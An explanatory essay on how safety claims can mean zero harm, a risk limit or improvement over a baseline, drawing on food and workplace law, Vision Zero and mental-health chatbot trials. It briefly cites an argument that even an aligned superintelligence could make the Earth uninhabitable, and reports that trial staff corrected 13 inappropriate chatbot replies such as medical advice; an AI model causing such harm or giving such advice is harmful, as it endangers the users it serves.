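# What counts as "enough" in a safety claim: eliminating harm or improving on the alternative

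## What "enough" can mean in a safety claim

A safety claim is a statement that a product, rule or precaution protects people well enough. Engineers make such claims about bridges and brakes, and AI companies make them about the systems they release. "Enough" can mean that no harm remains, that harm stays below some limit, or that people are better off than they would otherwise have been. Two people who use different meanings can agree on all the data and still disagree about whether the claim is true.

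Suppose a danger kills 100 people a year. The authorities introduce a protective measure that reduces those deaths to 25 a year but itself kills five people a year, for a total of 30. They have also set a limit of 20 deaths a year from the danger and the measure combined.

| Demand | Figure that counts | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody may die | 30 deaths | Fails |
| The measure may kill nobody | 5 deaths | Fails |
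| At most 20 people may die | 30 deaths | Fails |
| Fewer people must die than without the measure | 30 deaths instead of 100 | Passes, by 70 lives |

Every verdict in the table is correct. A critic is right that the measure kills people, and a defender is right that it saves 70 lives a year on balance. Counting the deaths more carefully would not settle their disagreement, because they agree on the count.

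The four demands also don't fall in a neat order from strict to lax. A measure after which nobody died would meet them all, but a measure that falls short of that can meet one and fail another. Suppose engineers redesign the measure so that it kills nobody but lets the old danger kill 40 people a year. The new version meets the demand to kill nobody, yet ten more people die each year than under the old one. Or suppose a much smaller danger kills 10 people a year, and a clumsy measure raises the total to 19. That total is within the limit of 20, but it includes nine more deaths than there would be without the measure.

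### Harm, risk and baseline

*Harm* covers more than death. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), an international guide for people who draft technical standards, also counts injury, damage to health, and damage to property or the environment. The invented case counts only deaths. Anyone who makes a safety claim has to state which harms it counts, because a measure that saves 70 lives and injures ten thousand people looks far better than it should if only deaths are counted.

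Nobody knows in advance how many people will die next year, so a forecast has to work with possible outcomes. *Expected harm* is the harm of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, all added up:

expected harm = p₁ × h₁ + p₂ × h₂ + … + pₙ × hₙ

The expected harm is p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + … + pₙhₙ, where h₁ is the harm in one possible outcome, p₁ is the probability of that outcome, and so on through all n outcomes, whose probabilities add up to 1. If exactly 30 people die every year, the expected harm is 30 deaths a year. If each year brings a 3% chance of a disaster that kills 1,000 people, and otherwise nobody dies, the expected harm is 0.03 × 1,000 + 0.97 × 0, which is also 30. The formula gives a steady loss and a rare catastrophe the same score, so anyone who thinks the difference matters has to account for it separately.

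The word "risk" also causes confusion. The entry *Risk* (2007) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes five common meanings, including the probability of an unwanted event and the event's expectation value, which is its probability times its severity. The risk of the disaster just described is 3% if "risk" means probability, and 30 deaths a year if it means expectation value. Expectation value is now the standard technical meaning in many disciplines. *Definitions and Terminology*, a chapter of engineering terms, traces the idea to a paper that De Moivre published in 1711. However, the Stanford entry cites linguistic evidence that technical definitions have had virtually no effect on how people outside the technical disciplines use the word.

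An estimate of expected harm is also only as accurate as the probabilities that go into it. If three safety valves each fail one time in a thousand, the chance that all three fail together is one in a billion, provided the failures are independent. But the encyclopedia's entry points out that a single fire can destroy all three if they stand in the same factory hall.

The *counterfactual* is what would happen if nobody took the measure: in the example, 100 deaths a year. The *baseline* is the particular alternative against which somebody compares the measure. Often the two coincide. They need not, though. If a rival measure would leave 25 people dead, a critic can reasonably take the rival as the baseline. The comparison itself is a subtraction:

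difference = expected harm with the measure − expected harm under the baseline

With the measure, 30 people die, compared with 100 if nothing is done and 25 with the rival. The measure therefore saves 70 lives if the baseline is doing nothing, but choosing it over the rival results in five more deaths.

*Marginal risk* is this difference, so a figure for it is meaningless without a stated baseline. *Absolute risk* is the total risk with the measure in place, which is 30 deaths a year in the example, whatever the baseline. A *risk limit* is a fixed maximum for absolute risk, 20 deaths a year in the example, and it doesn't depend on the baseline either.

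Engineers who write standards define safety by a limit of this kind. ISO/IEC define it as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", and an earlier edition of their guide (ISO/IEC, 1990) had much the same definition. What is tolerable depends on the context, and people should decide it case by case, according to Electropedia's *safety* (2023), an entry in IEC's online vocabulary. ISO/IEC say that the public often misunderstands "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, so they advise drafters to write "protective helmet" rather than "safety helmet".

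By that definition, the measure in the example is unsafe only because 30 is more than 20. Saving 70 lives does not make it safe, and it could cause five deaths and still be safe if the total were low enough. The guide also tells drafters to take care that a remedy for one risk does not result in another *intolerable* risk, which is a weaker requirement than creating no new risk at all.

### Preventing harm, causing none, and improving on the alternative

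Three demands lie behind many arguments about safety, and people often run them together.

The demand to prevent every harm from any source covers all 30 deaths, including the 25 that the measure failed to stop. Almost nothing that anyone builds could satisfy it. The demand to cause no harm oneself covers only the five deaths that the measure causes. It is easy to satisfy by doing nothing, though 100 people would then die. The demand to leave people better off overall means comparing the 30 deaths with the 100 that would occur without the measure, regardless of cause.

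This demand for overall improvement is the *comparative standard*, which requires expected outcomes to be better with the measure than under the baseline. The term *zero-harm standard* can refer to either the demand to prevent all harm or the demand to cause none, so it is easily misunderstood. For example, "Our product harms nobody" is a claim about the five, but a hurried listener can hear it as "nobody will come to harm", which is a claim about the 30.

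It is fairly common for real protective measures to hurt people. Before car makers introduced air bags on a large scale around 1990, safety engineers tested them in laboratory crashes with dummies of many sizes, including infants and pregnant women. The bags still injured a considerable number of people on the road, most of them slightly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Engineers then studied the accidents and made such injuries much rarer and less severe. So the number that corresponds to the five in the example may be unknown until the measure is in use, and it may fall afterwards if people keep studying the injuries.

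Moral philosophers have long debated whether those five deaths deserve separate attention. Consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, hold that doing harm is no worse than allowing it, so for them only the comparison of 30 with 100 matters. *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes two cases that James Rachels used to make a similar argument. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Rachels invited readers to agree that Smith behaves no worse than Jones, and concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

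Warren Quinn thought that such cases are irrelevant because they concern blame, while the distinction concerns justification. He thought that doing harm takes much stronger reasons to justify than allowing it, even though an unjustified killing and an unjustified letting die may be equally bad. His position does not rule out the measure in the example, but a defender of the measure needs a better reason for the five deaths than for the 25.

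Frances Kamm describes a case in which the net number of deaths clearly doesn't settle whether an act is permissible. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander could turn it onto another track, where it would kill five others. Kamm argues that the bystander must not turn it, even though five people die either way. Her reasoning would also count against a safety measure that saved five people by killing five others, although its marginal risk would be zero. The objection carries less weight when the measure would save 70 lives on balance, but someone who looks only at the difference between 30 and 100 can't take it into account.

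The five deaths may seem easier to accept if those people would have died anyway, but the totals don't show whether they would have. If all five would have been among the original 100, the measure saves 70 people and nobody dies who would otherwise have lived. If none of them would have been, it saves 75 people and kills five who would have survived without it. The difference matters greatly to those five, although the net gain is 70 lives in both cases.

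Even in the kinder version, the measure kills five people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the philosopher Frances Howard-Snyder. Franz, an SS officer, tortures someone to death. Had he stayed at home with a sore throat, his colleague Hans would have done it in the same way at the same time. Franz is still a killer, even though the victim would have died without him. "They would have died anyway" is therefore a good reply to the charge that a measure leaves people worse off, but not to the charge that it killed them.

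### The same question about AI

An AI system is *aligned* if it pursues what its makers, or humanity, want it to pursue. The word describes only the system's aims, so an aligned system can still fail to achieve them, much as a devoted doctor can lose a patient. A *superintelligence* is an AI system far more capable than humans in nearly every field.

Petillo (2024), in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, sets out an argument that even a superintelligence that started out aligned would in time make the Earth uninhabitable. Some of the disagreement in the online discussion below it was about what anyone could fairly ask of a protector. One reader objected that "works to protect" had never meant "control all relevant outcomes of". Nobody has figures for a superintelligence that correspond to the 100, the 30 and the five, but the same demands apply, and a system could meet one of them and fail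 another, just as the invented measure does.

Better estimates would help, but governments would still have to choose between the demands. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that governments initiated the report because a clear understanding of AI risks will allow institutions to act in proportion to those risks' severity and likelihood. Severity and likelihood are h and p in the formula for expected harm. Two governments could agree on both values, and one could still forbid a system because it exceeds a limit while the other allows it because it improves on what people have now.

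Somebody who has to judge a safety claim therefore needs answers to several questions:

1. Does the claim promise that no harm will occur, and could any measure keep that promise?
2. What is the baseline, and why that alternative rather than another?
3. If an AI developer compares its system with those of its competitors, what happens to total risk when the competitors do the same?
4. How did anyone measure the difference, and would the method have picked up a change for the worse?
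5. Do the people who bear the harm also receive the benefit?
6. How much total risk is tolerable, however favourable the comparison looks?
7. Could anyone undo the harm, and would waiting keep a better choice open?
8. If the protector is an aligned superintelligence, does the harm that it prevents outweigh the harm that its own existence brings?
9. What remains in dispute once everybody has agreed on a standard?

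## Testing a claim against zero harm

Critics of a safety measure often point out that people will still come to harm once it is in place. They are usually right, and defenders usually reply that zero harm is a useless test. The reply rests on a short argument:

1. A pass-or-fail test helps somebody choose between options only if some of them pass and others fail.
2. No available option, including doing nothing, would leave people entirely free of the harm in question.
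3. So every option fails the zero-harm test.
4. So the fact that one option fails is no reason to prefer another.

In a hypothetical case, 100 people die each year if nobody acts, 30 die with a safety measure and 25 die with its rival. All three options fail a standard of zero harm. Anyone who rejects the measure for that reason must also reject the rival and inaction, yet one of the three is going to happen.

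But the second premise, that no option passes the zero-harm test, is sometimes false. If the critic counts only the deaths that the measure itself causes, doing nothing passes, so the test favours it even though it leads to the most deaths. The premise is also false when the harm is narrow enough to eliminate. Anyone who uses the argument therefore has to check that the premise holds for the particular harm and options.

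The conclusion rules out zero harm only as a pass mark. People can still measure from zero, and ranking the three options by their distance from it gives the same order as comparing them with each other.

### Demsetz and the "nirvana" approach

The best-known version of the argument comes from economics, in Harold Demsetz's reply to Kenneth Arrow. Arrow had argued in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) that a free-enterprise economy would invest too little in invention. He concluded that the best allocation would require the government, or some other agency not governed by profit and loss, to finance research.

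In *Information and Efficiency* (1969), Demsetz objected that Arrow had found fault with the market without showing that the government would do better. He called this the "nirvana approach", in which somebody compares a real institution with an ideal one, finds a gap and declares the real one inefficient. Demsetz wanted economists to compare real institutions with each other instead. The Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023), a chapter from a Canadian think tank that favours free markets, likens Arrow to a skating judge who watches only one of two contestants and awards the prize to the other.

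Demsetz thought the nirvana approach invited three mistakes. The first, "the grass is always greener", is assuming that the untried alternative works well. The second, the "free lunch", is forgetting that improvements cost something. Arrow had complained that markets lacked certain contracts that would let inventors pass their risks on to others. Demsetz replied that if such contracts cost more to market than they are worth, their absence is no waste, just as mining is not inefficient merely because miners leave some ore in the ground. The third mistake is supposing that "people could be different". For instance, insured people tend to take less care, which Demsetz treated as a cost of insurance.

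All three occur in arguments about safety. A critic can assume that a rival measure would kill nobody, ignore its cost, or imagine a road where nobody drives drunk.

Demsetz claimed less than people sometimes think. Farmer Hayek's blog post *Demsetz on Comparative Institutions* (2015) quotes a passage in which he called Arrow's allegation of inefficiency "certainly" premature but only possibly wrong, since a better arrangement might exist. He also accepted the use of ideals. The Conversable Economist's blog post *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021) includes his remark that people may measure all the practical alternatives against an ideal and choose the one that seems likely to come closest to it.

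Demsetz's argument is also easy to overextend. He asked readers to *suppose* that the missing contracts would cost more than they were worth. The Fraser Institute chapter treats this supposition as a finding and calls the contracts' absence a "market success", without giving any figures for costs or benefits. A company makes the same mistake if it argues that because no product is perfectly safe, its own must be about as safe as products get.

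### The Delaney Clause

In 1958 the US Congress put a zero-risk test into food law. Under the Delaney Clause, no food additive counts as safe if it causes cancer in humans or animals, regardless of the amount or the additive's benefits.

Delaney was reacting to the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) decision to allow small quantities of Aramite, a pesticide known to cause cancer, in food. According to the history in *Les v. Reilly* (1992), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, he said the decision had opened a door that "should be slammed shut and locked". Scientists told Congress that nobody could yet determine a safe level for any substance that causes cancer, and that the law should therefore ban them all. This was a serious reason for choosing zero, because a regulator who doesn't know which doses are safe can't defend allowing any other amount.

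Zero was also attainable under the Delaney Clause, because a manufacturer can leave an additive out. The argument that every option fails a zero-harm test therefore doesn't apply to it. Some substances passed and others failed, but the result had little to do with how dangerous they were.

The trouble came from how the law treated pesticides. Regulators could set a maximum residue for raw food even if the pesticide was a carcinogen. Processed food was also legal if its residue stayed within that limit. But if processing concentrated the residue above the limit, it counted as a "food additive" and the zero-risk test applied. A 1987 National Academy of Sciences study, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cited in court, suggested that this kind of concentration might have little or no connection with the risk of cancer.

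Suppose one pesticide gives cancer to one consumer in ten million and becomes concentrated when growers dry grapes into raisins. Another gives cancer to one in a hundred thousand but does not become concentrated. The law would have banned the first and allowed the second, although the second carries a hundred times the cancer risk.

In 1988 the EPA found that four pesticides then permitted in processed food caused cancer. It tried to keep them on the market by interpreting the clause to allow "de minimis" risks, meaning risks too small to matter. The judges in *Les v. Reilly* rejected that interpretation, holding that the agency had no discretion once it had found that a substance caused cancer. They did not defend the policy as wise, but said that only Congress could change it.

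After the Supreme Court left the policy in place by declining to hear an appeal, the Los Angeles Times' *Zero-Risk Pesticide Policy Is Left Intact by Justices* reported EPA officials' estimate that at least 32 pesticides were carcinogens at some level and might be banned. Former EPA head William Reilly had warned that low-risk pesticides could be replaced by more harmful ones. This was a prediction, but it shows the weakness of the zero-risk policy, under which a regulator asks only whether a substance causes cancer and never has to consider what farmers will spray instead.

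In 1996 Congress exempted pesticide residues from the Delaney Clause and applied one standard to raw and processed food. The Congressional Research Service's *Pesticide Legislation* notes that Congress did not repeal the clause, despite widespread reports that it had. The statute, as published by Counsel Stack, now requires "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result" from a person's total exposure to the pesticide. *The Nation's New Pesticide Law*, by the campaign group Environmental Working Group, says officials had long taken such wording to mean a risk of about one in a million, which makes it in effect a numerical limit.

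The new law was stricter in some respects. Mondaq's retrospective on it, *Happy 30 Year Anniversary FQPA*, lists an extra tenfold safety margin for children and a duty to consider the combined risk from several pesticides. The House of Representatives passed the law 417 to 0.

The zero-risk test still applies to other additives. In January 2025, the FDA withdrew its approval of Red No. 3, a dye in food and swallowed medicines, in response to a petition (*Color Additive Petition From Center for Science in the Public Interest*, 2025). It acted under a matching clause for colour additives that Congress had passed in 1960. The petitioners had cited two studies in which male rats developed cancer after high exposures. But the FDA said that the dye causes cancer in those rats in a way that does not occur in humans, according to Quality Assurance Magazine's *FDA Bans Use of Red No. 3 in Food and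 Ingested Drugs*. The ban therefore didn't depend on any finding that the dye had harmed people. Since a dye only colours food, consumers lose little if it is banned unnecessarily, but they could lose much more from an unnecessary ban on a pesticide or a medicine.

### The benzene decision

The same question arose in US workplace law. Benzene is a solvent and a component of petrol, and it causes leukaemia at high exposures. In 1978 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. OSHA reasoned that nobody had shown any level of a carcinogen to be safe, so the law required the lowest level that industry could feasibly achieve. It did not estimate how many cases of leukaemia the change would prevent.

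The U.S. Supreme Court struck down OSHA's new limit in 1980, in *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*. Justice Stevens wrote in the leading opinion that "safe" is not the same as "risk-free". Driving a car and breathing city air both carry some risk, he noted, but few people would call them unsafe. Before OSHA could set a limit, it had to find that the workplace posed a "significant" risk.

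Stevens relied partly on the statute's history. An early version of the bill would have protected workers from "any" impairment of health. Senator Dominick asked his colleagues how anyone could meet that standard, given the mosquitoes in Florida and the black flies in Minnesota. Congress changed "any" to "material".

Stevens gave two examples to illustrate when a risk is "significant". If a drink of chlorinated water carries a one-in-a-billion chance of death from cancer, the risk is clearly not significant. If regularly inhaling petrol vapour that contains 2% benzene carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant and act on it. Stevens left the agency to judge risks in between, and said the requirement was not a "mathematical straitjacket".

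The two examples differ by a factor of a million, but one concerns a single drink and the other a regular exposure. Someone who has five drinks of water a day for 70 years has about 128,000 drinks. If the risks add up, the lifetime risk is about one in 8,000, which is much harder to dismiss as negligible than one in a billion.

The risk in the actual dispute also fell between the examples. An industry witness had testified that existing exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year working life, that comes to about one death per 2,000 workers. Stevens did not say whether such a risk is significant, but he objected that OSHA had never decided the question.

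Much of the disagreement was about who had to prove what when the risk was unknown. OSHA wanted industry to prove that some level of benzene was safe, while Stevens wanted the agency to show that a significant risk was more likely than not. Stevens rejected zero risk as the standard, but he did not make OSHA wait for certainty or for deaths before acting. The agency could make cautious assumptions where reputable science supported them, and could err on the side of too much protection.

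No majority of the Court joined the opinion, though people often quote it as the Court's view. Four of the nine justices supported the passage on "safe" and "risk-free". Three supported the part with the numerical examples, which Justice Powell did not join.

### When zero makes sense

Zero can still be a reasonable aim. Since 1997, Sweden has based its road safety work on Vision Zero, which aims for no deaths or serious injuries on the roads. Officials work towards this through interim targets. The ITF's *Road Safety Report 2021* (2021) gives the targets for 2030 as 50% fewer deaths and 25% fewer serious injuries than the 2017–2019 average. The government does not abandon the policy as a failure when people die on Swedish roads. The aim of zero serves to keep officials from treating any remaining number of deaths as good enough.

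The results are good, though they don't prove that the target produced them. Sweden had 210 road deaths in 2021, less than half as many as 25 years earlier, according to SAFER's *210 people were killed on the Swedish roads in 2021* (2022). The European Commission's *Country Profile Sweden* (2024) puts the rate for that year at 20 deaths per million inhabitants, compared with an EU average of 45. Yet between 2012 and 2021, deaths fell only slightly faster in Sweden than in the EU as a whole, by 26% compared with 25%. Preliminary figures in the European Commission's *EU road deaths drop by 3% in 2025* put Sweden's rate at 20 per million, the lowest in the EU but the same as in 2021.

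The EU has adopted the same aim for 2050. POLIS's *EU road deaths decline in 2025, but progress remains slow* (2026) reports about 19,400 deaths in 2025, 3% fewer than in 2024. If deaths kept falling by 3% a year, about 9,000 people would still die on EU roads in 2050. Anyone who sets a distant target of zero therefore also needs earlier targets, so that it is clear well before the deadline if progress is too slow.

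Trying to eliminate one harm can also increase another. Chlorine kills germs in drinking water but leaves traces of chloroform, which may cause cancer. The LSU Law Center's *Chlorine Chemistry Council brief* argues that chlorinated water is still safer than untreated water, because waterborne disease is much more dangerous than the chloroform. A water company that gave up chlorine to eliminate chloroform could make its customers sicker.

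Eliminating a harm can also be a realistic demand when the harm is narrow enough. OSHA concluded that it could not eliminate benzene from workplace air, but that most industries could prevent all skin contact with the liquid by giving workers gloves and other protective clothing. Tyre makers objected that their workers could not wear gloves for some tasks, so even this narrower goal had exceptions. The Supreme Court also struck down the ban on skin contact, because OSHA had to find that such contact posed a significant risk, not only that it could be prevented.

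The case for zero is different again when an adversary is looking for a way in. Suppose a building has *n* unlocked doors, and a burglar has a chance *q* of finding each one, independently of the others. The burglar gets in by finding any of them:

chance of a break-in = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

| Unlocked doors | Skilled burglar (q = 50%) | Careless burglar (q = 1%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9% | 9.6% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 4.9% |
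| 1 | 50% | 1% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

Locking five of the ten doors roughly halves the risk from the careless burglar but hardly affects the risk from the skilled one. Locking the last door does more to stop the skilled burglar than locking the first nine. "We have locked most of the doors" is therefore a weak safety claim when the burglar is skilled, and a critic who points to the one still open has a fair objection.

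Zero here means no open doors, which the owner controls, rather than no harm from burglary. The owner may have overlooked a door, in which case making every door harder to find can be more useful than declaring that none is open.

### Finding out what a speaker means by zero

"Nobody should be harmed" can express a test, a target or a claim about one particular harm. A few questions usually bring out which one the speaker has in mind:

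1. **Which harm, and from what cause?** If the speaker names something specific, such as skin contact with benzene, ask whether anybody can eliminate it and what other harm might increase as a result.
2. **What would you do if one person were still harmed?** A speaker who would reject the measure is using zero as a test. One who would keep the measure and go on improving it is using zero as a target.
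3. **If zero is a test, which available option passes it?** If none does, ask which option the speaker would choose instead, and compare the two. If one does, check whether it is worse in ways that the test leaves out.
4. **If zero is a target, what should happen by when?** Without an interim figure and a date, nobody can tell whether the effort is working.
5. **Is somebody searching for the remaining gap?** If so, ask how much protection the measure gives while that gap is still open.

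Slogans often leave the meaning of "safe" unclear. After the Supreme Court left *Les v. Reilly* standing, Al Meyerhoff, an attorney for the environmental group that had sued the EPA, told the Los Angeles Times that "Legal food should be safe food". Most people would agree, whatever they mean by "safe". Meyerhoff's group was testing safety against zero risk, because it had sued to have the law applied as written, which meant a ban however small the risk.

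The opposite mistake is to treat every criticism as a demand for perfection. "Nothing is perfectly safe" is a good answer to somebody who would reject every option. It does not answer a critic who has found a cheap way to prevent the five deaths that the measure causes, who prefers the rival measure with 25 deaths, or who objects that 30 deaths exceed the agreed limit of 20. People who doubt that aligning an AI system would be enough to keep humanity safe are similarly told that their point is trivial because no protector can prevent everything. Whether that reply is fair depends on what they claimed.

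The benzene case is open to this mistake. OSHA proposed a limit of 1 part per million, not zero, and Stevens expressly gave no opinion on what findings the evidence might support. But somebody could quote "safe" and "risk-free" to suggest that the workers' side wanted the impossible, or that the Court had found 10 parts per million to be safe. The evidence included a study that found seven more leukaemia deaths than expected among about 600 workers over 25 years. Those workers had breathed more benzene than workers did by the time of the case, so the study could not show how dangerous 10 parts per million was. But seven in 600 is more than one in a hundred, over ten times the risk that Stevens thought a reasonable person might well call significant.

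## Choosing what to compare with

Anyone who stops requiring zero harm has to compare real options instead, and has to name the alternative before "better than the alternative" means anything.

Suppose 8 of every 1,000 people who use an online health service come to harm. The figure is 12 for people who get no help, 5 for those who see a professional, and 10 for users of a rival product. The company can truthfully say that its users come to harm a third less often than people who get no help, while a critic can truthfully say that they come to harm 60% more often than people who see a professional.

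Neither of them described what people do now. Suppose professionals have time for only 300 of every 1,000 people and the other 700 get no help. If everyone starts with the same risk, 300 × 0.005 + 700 × 0.012 = 9.9 people in 1,000 come to harm. Ten years ago, when professionals had time for 800, the figure was 6.4. The best arrangement available today would send 300 people to professionals and the other 700 to the new service, and 7.1 people in 1,000 would come to harm.

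| Baseline | Harmed per 1,000 | If all 1,000 use the service instead (8 harmed) |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 12 | Better by 4 |
| The rival product | 10 | Better by 2 |
| Present practice | 9.9 | Better by 1.9 |
| Best feasible option | 7.1 | Worse by 0.9 |
| Practice ten years ago | 6.4 | Worse by 1.6 |
| Best proven option (a professional for everyone) | 5 | Worse by 3 |

Doing nothing is the right baseline for finding out whether the service does any good. It is a low bar, and it can be vague because people without the service might ask a friend, search the web or wait for a better product. Current practice is the baseline for predicting what will change when the service arrives, but the worse current practice is, the easier it is to beat.

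The best proven option shows how much better people could do. It can be an unfair pass mark, because 700 of the 1,000 people can't get a professional, and refusing them the service would leave them with a risk of 12 instead of 8. The best feasible option avoids this problem and is usually the most useful baseline for a decision. It is also the hardest to establish, because people disagree about what is feasible. For example, hiring more professionals is feasible for a health minister but not for a patient who needs help tonight.

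A comparison with a fixed earlier date shows a decline that one with present practice would miss. In the example, the service improves on present practice but not on practice ten years ago.

### Placebos, waiting lists and active treatments

Medical researchers have to choose a baseline whenever they design a controlled trial. They randomly assign people to the new treatment or to a control group, and the baseline is whatever the control group receives.

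A placebo is a dummy treatment that looks like the real one. Both groups expect the same benefit, so a difference between them comes from the treatment itself. People on a waiting list get the treatment only after the trial, so a difference between them and the treated group also includes the effects of hope, attention and having something to do. An active control is another treatment that might work, so researchers can test whether the new one is better.

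It is hard to make a placebo for a conversation, so researchers who test therapy chatbots often need another control. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence* describes a two-week trial of Woebot, a self-help chatbot. One group used a version with generative AI, which composes its own replies, and the other used a version that followed fixed rules. The researchers chose the rule-based control to isolate the effect of the generative AI, so the trial could not show whether either version was better than no chatbot. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* compares a therapy chatbot with a chatbot based on ordinary ChatGPT and with a group that only filled in assessments. The ChatGPT-based chatbot is a sensible baseline for people who would otherwise talk to ChatGPT about their troubles.

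Ethics also limits the choice of comparison. The World Medical Association (WMA) adopted the Declaration of Helsinki, its code for medical research, in 1964 and last revised it in 2024. Under the current text, researchers must test a new treatment against the best proven one. They may use a placebo or no treatment if no proven treatment exists, or if there are compelling scientific reasons and participants run no additional risk of serious or irreversible harm by missing the best proven treatment. The second exception makes the current rule looser than the 2000 revision, which, according to the WMA's *Background information on the Declaration of Helsinki*, favoured placebos only where no proven treatment existed.

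The Declaration therefore takes the best proven option as its normal baseline. But it governs how researchers treat participants, not how companies advertise, so a company can still advertise a comparison with a waiting list as if it were a comparison with a therapist.

### The Therabot trial

Therabot is a generative AI therapy chatbot built at Dartmouth College in the United States. Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau tested it on 210 adults recruited through online advertisements (*Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*). The participants had major depression or generalised anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers gave 106 participants access to Therabot and put the others on a waiting list.

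For four weeks, the Therabot group received a daily prompt to use the app, and they kept access for another four. They sent 260 messages each on average and spent about six hours on the app. Their symptoms of all three conditions fell significantly more than those of the waiting-list group, at both four and eight weeks.

Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reported that symptoms fell by 51% on average among Therabot users with depression. That figure compares users' symptoms with their own at the start of the trial. People often join a trial when they feel especially bad, and some of them recover without treatment. If symptoms had fallen by 20% among people on the waiting list, who did not use Therabot, for example, Therabot would account for only 31 of the 51 percentage points.

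The trial supports the claim that some people do better over eight weeks with Therabot than on a waiting list. No group saw a therapist, so the trial doesn't show that Therabot is as good as one. Users rated their bond with the chatbot about as highly as patients rate theirs with a therapist in ordinary outpatient care, but people can trust a chatbot without recovering as well as they would with a therapist. Heinz and colleagues called for a trial with an active control and for a comparison with in-person therapy.

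The researchers also did not test Therabot on its own. Staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as users expressing suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. The trial therefore showed that a supervised chatbot did better than the waiting list. A company that sold the chatbot without the staff could not rely on this result to show that its product was safe.

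### Later trials with active controls

Anat Shoshani of Reichman University in Israel and her colleagues compared a chatbot called Kai with a waiting list and group therapy led by a psychologist. Vidal's *Bénéfices d'une IA conversationnelle sur les symptômes anxieux et le bienêtre d'étudiants*, a French medical news report, gives the results. The participants were 995 distressed students without suicidal thoughts. On a 21-point anxiety scale, the average score in the Kai group fell from 7.27 to 6.28, while scores in the other two groups rose. At the end, Kai's advantage was 2.17 points over group therapy and 2.15 over the waiting list.

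Kai's lead over group therapy on anxiety was almost the same as its lead over waiting, so group therapy did no better against anxiety than waiting did. It would therefore be misleading to say that a chatbot beat a psychologist. The groups had about 20 members and met weekly for an hour and a half, so each student can have had only a few minutes of individual attention. The result doesn't show how Kai would compare with a therapist who sees one patient at a time. For depression, group therapy looked better than waiting, and Kai's lead over it was only 0.68 points. The advantage in depression was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for other variables.

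Stockholm University's *AI or human?* (2026) used a stronger baseline. Internet-based cognitive behavioural therapy with a therapist's support is already known to reduce social anxiety, and the study compared human and AI feedback in such a programme. It reports that social anxiety fell almost as much with AI feedback, although participants had expected more from a human. This supports a claim about who gives the feedback, but it is not evidence that a chatbot can replace the whole treatment.

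Summaries of many trials can hide the baseline. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* lists a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of results) of 18 chatbot trials. The control was a waiting list in five trials, books in four, no treatment in two and the patients' usual treatment in two. The meta-analysis nevertheless concluded that chatbots reduce depression about as much as face-to-face therapy in the short term. None of the listed controls was explicitly face-to-face therapy, so the conclusion presumably rests on a comparison between separate sets of trials, whose patients may have differed.

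A later meta-analysis, *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, found a moderate benefit for depression (0.40 standard deviations across ten trials) and almost none for anxiety (across eight trials). It is hard to base a safety claim on such an average if the control group was on a waiting list in one trial and read a self-help book in another.

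### How much worse is still good enough

"Almost as much" raises the question of how large a shortfall is acceptable. Researchers answer it with a non-inferiority trial, in which they try to show that a new treatment is not worse than the standard one by more than a margin they set in advance.

Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, describe two ways of setting the margin. The first preserves part of the standard treatment's advantage over a placebo, typically at least half. The second sets the margin at the largest loss doctors would accept given the new treatment's other advantages, such as fewer side effects. Researchers are supposed to use the narrower margin.

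Suppose a standard drug cures 80% of patients and a placebo cures 60%. The drug's advantage is 20 percentage points, so requiring a new drug to preserve half of it allows a margin of 10 points. If doctors would accept a cure rate at most 5 points lower in exchange for fewer side effects, the margin is 5 points.

Suppose the new drug cures 78% of patients in a trial with about 2,000 people in each group. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true differences that fit the data, runs from 4.5 points worse to 0.5 points better. Even the lower end is within the 5-point margin, so the drug passes. With only 500 people in each group, the same cure rates give an interval from about 7 points worse to 3 points better, and the drug fails. A pass means the drug is probably less than 5 points worse, which is a weaker claim than "just as good".

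The method also depends on a sound comparator. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* warns that showing one unproven treatment to be no worse than another usually teaches researchers little. *Through the looking glass* explains that a non-inferiority trial may also pass because researchers measured symptoms too crudely to detect a real difference, a flaw that would probably make a superiority trial fail. The European Medicines Agency therefore recommends adding a placebo group wherever possible, though doctors often can't ethically withhold a treatment that works. The waiting list did a similar job in the Kai trial, because without it nobody could have seen that group therapy had failed to reduce anxiety.

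### When each comparison is with the last winner

Suppose researchers test each new drug against the one approved just before it, and each new drug's cure rate is 4 percentage points lower. After five approvals, the cure rate has fallen from 80% to 60%. Each drug was within the 5-point margin of the one before it, but the fifth cures no more people than the placebo did.

Medical researchers call this decline "bio-creep". It would go that far only through bad luck or bad trials. In a sound trial with 2,000 patients in each group, a drug that is truly 4 points worse would pass only about one time in ten, because its measured result has to be well inside the margin. Flawed trials pass worse drugs more often. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of participants switch to the other group's treatment, the chance of wrongly declaring a treatment non-inferior can rise from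 2.5% to between 8 and 10%. Switching makes the two groups more alike, so the difference between the treatments looks smaller than it is.

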